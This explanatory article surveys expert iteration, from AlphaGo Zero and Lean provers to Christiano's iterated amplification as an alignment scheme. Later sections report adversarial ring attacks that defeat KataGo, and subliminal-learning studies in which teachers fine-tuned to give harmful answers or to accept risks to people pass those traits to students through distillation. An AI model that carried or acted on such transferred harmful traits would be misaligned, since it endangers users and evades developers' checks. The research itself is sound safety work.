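The first version of this work came out after DeepMind had submitted its paper on AlphaGo Zero but before the paper appeared. That version had only a policy network, and Anthony and colleagues published the addition of a value network after DeepMind's paper. The two systems share the visit-distribution target but differ in other ways:

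| | Hex player | AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Who plays the training games | The student | The search |
| Positions used | One per game | All |
| Value target | Winner of the student's games | Winner of the search's games |
| How the search judges positions | Random play and a value network | Value network only |
| First teacher | Plain MCTS | Search with a random network |
| Test for new networks | None | Win more than 55% |
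| Computation in training | 1 unit | About 100,000 units |

### How much one pass of the network absorbs

In its first run, AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and 4.9 million games. It then beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. A second run, with a network about twice as deep, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting player beat AlphaGo Master, which had won 60–0 against top professionals online, by 89 games to 11. Master used much the same algorithm, but its training began with human games.

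Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to copy human experts. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than the self-taught network (54.3% against 49.0%), but the self-taught program became the stronger player within 24 hours. Network design also affected playing strength. Among networks trained on the same self-play games and used to guide the same search, the best design was about 1,200 Elo stronger than the one used in AlphaGo Lee.

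The table shows the ratings after the 40-day run, with five seconds per move for every program that searches.

| Player | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |

Without search, the network plays the move to which it assigns the highest probability. A single pass makes it nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 using a search spread over 176 graphics processors. It is still rated 2,130 Elo points below the same network with search. The Elo formula predicts that it would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program, but this is a long extrapolation, because the scale links the two through players of intermediate strength.

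Part of the gap between the network and the search exists because the tournament search ran for five seconds per move, about 12 times as long as the searches that supplied the training targets. The rest probably comes from calculation that is hard to compress into one pass through the network. For example, AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders, chains of forced captures that can cross the whole board, late in its training, although human players learn to read them early. More copying alone cannot close the gap, because a better network also improves the search.

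In smaller games the student network can get closer to the strength of the search. In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) took networks from the start, middle and end of one training run on 9-by-9 Hex and found that adding an MCTS with 800 simulations improved them by 481, 244 and 171 Elo respectively. In separate runs with AlphaGo Zero-style training, the search added 123 Elo to the final network on the 9-by-9 board and 269 on a 13-by-13 board. These figures are not comparable with those for Go, because the games started from every possible opening move, including many that largely decide the game.

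### What the loop needs

Expert iteration needs a simulator for trying out actions, a reliable score at the end, a search that beats the network guiding it, and a supply of starting points. Board games provide starting points through self-play from the empty board, but mathematics does not.

| | Go | Formal proof | Language-model reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Rules of the game | Proof checker | The text so far, plus the output of any tools |
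| Final score | Winner | Whether the checker accepts the proof | Whether the answer matches a key or passes tests |
| Stronger policy to copy | MCTS | Tree search, or many sampled proofs and the checker | Many sampled answers and a check |
| Starting points | Self-play | Large sets of formal statements | Large sets of questions |

MCTS relies on visiting the same positions repeatedly, which is difficult when there are too many possible actions or when chance affects what happens next. Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues replaced the tree with *policy gradient search*, which makes a temporary copy of the policy network and updates part of it with REINFORCE after each batch of simulations, so the copy adapts to the current game. In direct play, policy gradient search was on average about 65 Elo stronger than the same search without the updates, and 20 Elo weaker than MCTS. Small differences between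 searches can compound over training. As a teacher in expert iteration, policy gradient search produced a player that beat MoHex 2.0 by 375 games to 273, while the search without updates produced one that lost to MoHex 2.0 by 540 to 108. MCTS produced stronger networks than either.

When a model writes text, sampling many attempts and checking them can replace the tree search. If a model proves a theorem in 10% of attempts, 32 attempts will include at least one proof 97% of the time. Training on the accepted proofs raises the success rate of a single attempt, so the next round can prove harder theorems. But if the model succeeds only once in a million attempts, 32 samples will almost certainly contain no proof to train on.

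### Formal proof

Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that treats proving in Lean as a single-player game. The state consists of the known facts and the remaining goals. An action is a *tactic*, a short command that carries out one proof step. Each tactic lowers the score by one point, so the value network in effect estimates how many steps remain.

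AlphaProof uses a version of PUCT adapted to proofs. No search could list every possible tactic, so the network proposes a sample and adds more at states that the search visits often. If a tactic splits a goal into several parts that all need proof, the search favours the part that looks hardest. Unlike AlphaGo Zero's network, which learns to predict the search's visit distribution, AlphaProof's network learns to predict the tactics in completed proofs and disproofs. The system discards failed attempts.

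To obtain enough problems, DeepMind had a language model translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were wrong, but AlphaProof could still learn by trying to prove or disprove the resulting statements. The translation took about 100,000 chip-days on Google's AI chips, and the main training took another 80,000. The finished network solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations per problem, a rate earlier versions could not reach even with far more search.

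For the hardest problems, AlphaProof runs the training loop again on variants of the problem it is trying to solve. With this extra training it solved 58.3% of past Olympiad problems, compared with 43.7% for a long search alone. At the 2024 Olympiad it solved three of the five non-geometry problems, after two to three days of extra training for each. Together with a separate geometry system, it earned a silver medallist's score.

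Xin, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL*, used expert iteration to train BFS-Prover-V2. In each round, a best-first search guided by the current model makes about 10 million proof attempts, and the model trains on the successful ones. Training leaves out tactics to which the model already assigns high probability, as well as those with very low probability, which tend to be needlessly complicated.

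Progress still stalled, which Xin and colleagues attribute to the model settling into a narrow style of proof. In a "soft reset", they used the current prover to solve all the old problems again, often with shorter proofs, and then trained a fresh copy of the original language model on a filtered set of those proofs. The score dropped at first and then passed its old peak. BFS-Prover-V2 reached 95.08% on miniF2F, a benchmark of mostly high-school competition problems, using a second model to break theorems into smaller goals.

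Training only on successful proofs ignores failed attempts. The first version of the system, described in *BFS-Prover* (2025), could also train the model to prefer working tactics to ones that Lean rejected. Other provers write a whole proof at once. According to *Prover Agent* (2025), Goedel-Prover-V2 extends expert iteration with corrections based on the checker's feedback, while Kimina-Prover relies on large-scale reinforcement learning.

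By 2026, general language models could match or beat such specialised provers. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) let models write proofs, read Lean's error messages and try again, with no prescribed search. GPT-5.5 solved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection from an undergraduate competition. On 100 research conjectures with known solutions, DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 50, as many as AlphaProof, for less than $0.30 per problem, and 64 with a higher limit. These results weaken the case for building a separate prover, but they do not settle whether expert iteration is a good way to train a model, because they concern how to use one that is already trained.

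Lean guarantees that a proof fits the statement as written, but a person must check that the statement means what it should. Moalla and colleagues' system disproved a Lean statement of the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians had already proved, because the Lean statement lacked a necessary condition.

### Tree search and policy gradients in language models

*When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) distinguishes between using tree search to improve a language model's answers directly and using it to produce training data. Search has been less successful as a source of training data for language models than for board games. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that DeepSeek, in its report on the reasoning model R1, said it had difficulty using MCTS to improve a model repeatedly. The paper also cites evidence that tree-based training often does about as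 well as simpler policy-gradient methods.

One cause may be the way the search counts visits. In Go, two simulations that make the same move add to the same count, but a language model can express one idea in many ways, and each wording gets its own count. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the search had explored one solution by substitution eight times. It had visited a reworded version of that solution once and a different method once, so it gave both the same exploration bonus. They prove that in a simplified setting where every inferior idea has m equivalent wordings, counting the wordings separately eventually requires m times as much exploration.

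Their remedy estimates how familiar an idea is from the model's internal activations. Each time an activation pattern occurs during the search, a small extra network trains to predict a new set of random coin flips, scored as +1 or −1. If a pattern occurs only once, the network can memorise its flips. If it occurs often, the best prediction is the average of its flips, which is close to zero. A larger prediction therefore indicates a rarer pattern, and similar patterns share their counts.

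The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics competitions. DAPO is a policy-gradient method without a tree.

| Model and training | Direct answers | Search when answering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, DAPO | 21.6% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MCTS | 22.3% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MCTS with shared counts | 24.3% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, DAPO | 52.0% | 59.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, MCTS | 53.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, MCTS with shared counts | 54.0% | 66.5% |

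Training with standard MCTS improved direct answers by only 0.7 and 1.3 points over DAPO. Shared counts helped more, but the best tree-free method with an added incentive to explore came within 0.4 points of that result on both models. Searching at answer time added much more, 5 to 13 points, so these models, like AlphaGo Zero's network, learned only part of what search could do. Some of that gain may resemble the gain from a majority vote, because the search rewarded answers that agreed with most of the others it produced. The experiment is also not a pure test of distillation, because the models were trained with policy-gradient updates that used the tree's value for each step, not trained to copy its visit distributions.

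Developers often prefer policy gradients when they can check final answers automatically. GRPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, samples a group of answers to one question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. It needs neither a search tree nor a network to judge unfinished reasoning. GRPO is closely related to training on accepted samples. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, basic REINFORCE learns only from the correct answers, as training on accepted samples does. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so the model learns from the wrong answers too.

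Another approach is to run the search where it works well and turn the results into text. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained search programs on board games by expert iteration, then converted the searches into written explanations of the chosen move, an alternative and a likely reply. Training Qwen3-4B-Base on this material, which contained no mathematics problems, raised its average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1 to 36.6 and its win rate in games outside the training set from 15% to 45%. The model had no previous training in following instructions, so part of the improvement in mathematics may come from learning to set out an answer. The benefit varied between models.

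## AlphaGo Zero as a precedent for alignment

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher at OpenAI, published the post *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* in October 2017, just after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. He suggested applying AlphaGo Zero's training loop to *alignment*, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want.

A reinforcement learner maximises a reward, and for many important tasks nobody knows how to write a reward that captures what people care about. AlphaGo Zero's network learns from its own search instead. Christiano calls the search an *amplification* of the network, because it calls the network many times to reach a better decision. Training then distils that decision back into the network. If A is the model, each round is

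A(next) = Distill(Amplify(A))

The loop approaches a fixed point, a policy that another round leaves unchanged. The argument for alignment goes as follows:

1. The starting model is aligned, or close to it.
2. Amplification makes the model more capable and keeps it aligned.
3. Distillation preserves enough of both the capability and the alignment.
4. The loop can therefore run until the model is very capable, and it will still be aligned.

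Christiano's post discusses amplification and leaves the premise about distillation unstated. The parts correspond like this:

| | AlphaGo Zero | Christiano's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Network that gives move probabilities and a value | Model that answers questions, for example |
| Amplification | MCTS | Splitting a question into parts, or thinking longer |
| Distillation | Training on the visit distribution | Training on the amplified system's answers |
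| Outside check | Winner of the game | None |

Christiano concedes that MCTS would not preserve alignment if it pursued a simple goal in the real world. A commenter, Ofer, explained that a strong enough search for the maximum of an imperfect measure will find outcomes that people do not want. Christiano hopes that letting a model "think longer" might work better, because a model that already wants to be aligned, in some sense, could become both smarter and more aligned that way. The post offers no evidence for this.

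Christiano describes AlphaGo Zero's amplification as MCTS plus a *rollout*, a simulated game played to the end to see who wins. AlphaGo Zero's search actually uses the network's value estimates instead of rollouts, and the actual winner serves only as a training target. This error doesn't undermine the argument, which needs only a procedure that improves the policy. But without rollouts, a single search rarely reaches the end of the game until late in play, so it can share the network's misjudgements.

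### Training without a reward

In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) turned the idea into a training method called iterated amplification. It is meant for tasks that people can neither perform nor judge well, such as designing a transit system. Rewarding a measurable substitute for good performance on these tasks is risky. For example, an agent that maximises users' reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate them.

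In the paper's notation, Amplifyᴴ(X) is a human expert H working with several copies of a model X. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H receives a question, puts a series of subquestions to X and combines the answers.
2. A second model, H′, learns to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X trains to give those answers directly.

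At first X answers at random, so it can learn only the answers H can find alone. Once X knows these, H can combine them to answer slightly harder questions, and X then learns those answers too. X receives no reward for good answers. The standard for a good answer is implicit in how H splits the questions and combines the answers. Christiano and colleagues call this the key difference from expert iteration.

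They tested the method on five algorithmic tasks. In one, X sees a rule for shuffling 64 items and has to state where an item ends up after, say, 13 shuffles. H asks X where the item is after six shuffles, then where an item in that position would be after six more, and looks up the effect of the last shuffle. X has to learn to give the final answer in one step.

| Task | Question | Queries to H |
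|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where is an item after k shuffles? | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined through other variables? | 6,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains this point? | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from one point of a network to another? | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all inputs that match a pattern? | 10,000 |

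X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than a model trained on the correct answers. That model needed tens of millions of labelled examples, while iterated amplification needed only thousands or tens of thousands of queries to H. Iterated amplification also took about twice as much computation per question, because producing each target requires several calls to both X and H′.

A hand-coded program played the part of H, so the experiments do not show whether people can usefully split up real problems, or whether a model could learn to imitate them when they do. The experiments also measured accuracy, not alignment, since a program that splits up graph problems has no values to pass on. The training relied on some ground truth from outside, because H always received the correct answer when it asked one of the simplest questions, such as where a single shuffle sends an item.

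Language model developers have since used a similar loop on a much larger scale. Deep Cogito's *Cogito v1 Preview* (2025) introduced models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, trained by "Iterated Distillation and Amplification", a common name for Christiano's scheme. The model uses extra computation on a problem, for instance by reasoning at length, checking answers or sampling several, which is close to what Christiano meant by thinking longer. It is then trained to reach the better result directly.

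A few months later, Deep Cogito's *Cogito v2 Preview* (2025) extended the method to 671 billion parameters. The largest model matched a recent version of DeepSeek R1 with reasoning that was 60% shorter, as expected if it had absorbed part of the process. However, no comparison separates the loop's effect from that of the rest of the training. Deep Cogito calls the method an alignment strategy but reports only tests of ability, and its description of amplification includes no human directing the work.

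### Correcting errors

In a comment on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Charlie Steiner pointed out that someone wins a simulated game of Go even if both players move at random. A model that answers questions with the help of its own copies gets no such signal. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than iterated amplification in general, and said this partly motivated the 2018 experiments. Those experiments showed that training can be stable without a reward, at least when the simplest questions get correct answers.

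Another difficulty is that a win rate measures only how well a program plays. If AlphaGo Zero had become less aligned as it improved, it is not obvious what that would have looked like. Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, distinguished an aligned but weak program, which tries to win and fails, from a capable but misaligned one, which skilfully steers the game towards something other than victory. The second case could happen if the program's value network gave high ratings to arbitrary positions and its search then steered towards them.

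By this definition, AlphaGo Zero is slightly misaligned whenever it overrates a bad position. But when the search explores such a position, the positions that follow turn out to be worse than expected, and training corrects the estimate. Mennen concludes that search increases both capability and alignment, while distillation decreases both because the copy is imperfect. Distillation can therefore be imperfect, as long as the next round of amplification corrects the damage.

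A simple model shows how much depends on this condition. Suppose each distillation adds d percentage points of error, and each amplification removes a fraction c of the error already there:

e(next) = (1 − c)e + d

The error settles at d/c. If d is 1 point and amplification corrects half the errors, the error settles at 2 points. If amplification corrects only a twentieth, the error settles at 20 points, and if amplification corrects none, the error keeps growing. In Go, c is probably high for mistakes that often decide games. In iterated amplification, c would depend on how many of the model's mistakes the human notices.

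### The cost of safe distillation

Ofer considered distillation the hardest part of the proposal to make safe. A student trained to predict good answers may reach them by a different method from the one that produced them. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their trained model may solve a task "in a totally different way" from the human's decomposition, but see this as an advantage because splitting a problem into parts can be inefficient. It is a drawback for safety, because a human who approved every step of the decomposition has not approved the student's method.

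Another commenter, Wei Dai, replied that Christiano had already proposed three remedies: adversarial training (searching for inputs that make the model fail and training on them), formal verification, and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. Christiano thought all three were very difficult but saw no convincing reason why they could not work.

Ofer then objected that a developer who accepts only safe training methods will fall behind one who accepts any method. He guessed that there was a 5% chance that an aligned system of this kind would take at most twice as long to build as an unrestricted one, a 30% chance that it would take at most ten times as long, and a 60% chance that it would take at most a hundred times as long. He knew of no strong evidence either way. Christiano had been more optimistic in 2017, when he gave perhaps a 50% chance that the basic strategy could eventually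 train harmless agents as capable as the best of their kind.

### Blind spots in Go programs

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns from self-play with MCTS much as AlphaGo Zero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo. During its search, the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then tricks it into letting the ring be captured. The adversary loses to amateurs, but it has beaten KataGo even when KataGo ran 10 million simulations per move.

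Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, report that the original adversary won 97% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move. They then tested several defences. KataGo's developer had already begun to start a small share of self-play games from positions with such rings. Tseng and colleagues themselves ran nine rounds in which an adversary looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against it. Both defences worked well against the attacks used in training, but new adversaries still found ways to win:

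| Defence | New attack | KataGo's simulations per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Ring positions in self-play | Repeated gifts of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Long ring, by a separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |

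KataGo is already superhuman at about 64 simulations per move. Tseng and colleagues also trained a Go program with a transformer, a different type of network, and ring attacks beat it too. They suspect that self-play causes the weakness, because a program that only plays an opponent that evaluates positions the same way may never learn that it misjudges ring-shaped groups.

These results weaken Mennen's account of how errors get corrected. KataGo's search and network both misjudge the rings, so even a perfect copy of the search would have the same weakness. The training loop has settled on a policy that plays superhuman Go on average but fails in positions that amateurs can handle. In the simple model above, c is close to zero for this kind of error, even though every game has a true winner. The results also count against adversarial training as a way to make distillation safe, because Go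 is an unusually favourable case in which the attacker has few legal moves and the defender starts out far stronger than any human.

The attacks do not show that KataGo no longer optimizes for winning. Overrating a ring of stones is a small alignment failure by Mennen's definition, but it looks just like an ordinary mistake. The experiments also do not distinguish errors introduced by distillation from errors already in the search's targets.

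### Traits hidden in training data

A student can also acquire traits from its teacher that nothing in the training data seems to express. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. A language model told to love owls writes sequences of numbers, and a second model is trained on them. The student then answers "owl" more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the teacher and student had to share a base model for the trait to transfer.

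Theory offers an explanation. Suppose the teacher's training changed the shared starting parameters by a small amount Δ. This changes its outputs by about JΔ, where the matrix J contains the sensitivity of each output to each parameter. If the student reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first small training step changes its parameters by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

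Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves away from the teacher's change, whatever the training data is about. As *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes, the original argument assumes a single step from the shared starting point, while real training takes many.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training small added matrices instead of the original parameters. With matrices of a suitable size, training on numbers raised the share of one model's answers that mentioned wolves from 8.9% to 50.4%. With much larger matrices, the share was 10.3%, and the effect generally disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also mostly disappeared when the system prompt, the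 standing instruction at the start of a conversation, differed between training and testing. However, *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) demonstrates subliminal learning on seven new tasks and treats it as a general phenomenon.

The student may also pick up only the topic of a preference, and not whether the teacher likes or dislikes it. In Amjith and colleagues' experiments, the original model named a cat as an animal it loved in 8% of answers. This rose to 42% after training by a teacher that loved cats and to 39% after training by one that hated them. The direction did carry over for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite in 65% of answers after training by a teacher that loved it and 3% after training by one that hated it.

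More serious traits can pass to a student too. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned teachers to give harmful responses in one narrow area, such as medical advice. Students then learned from these teachers on harmless prompts. The table shows how often students based on Llama-3.1-8B gave coherent but misaligned answers, compared with 6.7% for the original model and 83.3% for the teachers.

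| Training method | Varied everyday prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2% | 24.5% |
| Matching the teacher's full distribution on its own text | 71.5% | 31.8% |

The on-policy distillation results show that the student's own text can carry the trait as well as the teacher's. Removing misaligned answers from the student's text before each update did not help. Askin and colleagues also used LoRA, so their results do not show whether the effect would occur with full fine-tuning.

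Aligned teachers, by contrast, brought misaligned students back almost to the original model's level under all three methods, perhaps because the students had received extensive safety training before the experiment. This is encouraging for Christiano's proposal, and for merged models such as Reflection's Beam, which had an alignment expert among its teachers. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) reports better results when developers align a large model before distilling it. If distillation comes first, the small model may produce some desirable behaviours so rarely that alignment training has little to strengthen.

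A teacher can sometimes pass on a trait to a student with a different base model. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) trained one version of Qwen3-32B to accept risks to people in pursuit of a business goal and another to avoid them. Both versions then answered the same science and mathematics questions, and students with other base models trained on the correct answers. In tests where a business goal conflicted with human safety, Granite-4.1-8B avoided harm in 51.5% of cases after learning from the cautious teacher and 28.1% after learning from the other. The two teachers would have chosen different words at only about 2% of positions in these answers, but leaving those positions out of training reduced the gap from 23.5 points to 9.5. With teachers based on a Mistral model, the effect was weaker, and almost absent in Granite.

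In iterated amplification, the teacher consists largely of copies of the student. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), traits transfer most consistently in this situation. If one round introduced a harmful trait, distillation could pass it on to the next even if the human had checked every answer in the training data. But the researchers gave their teachers these traits on purpose, so the experiments do not show that copying an aligned teacher produces a misaligned student. They also cover only one round of distillation, with no amplification afterwards that might have removed the trait.
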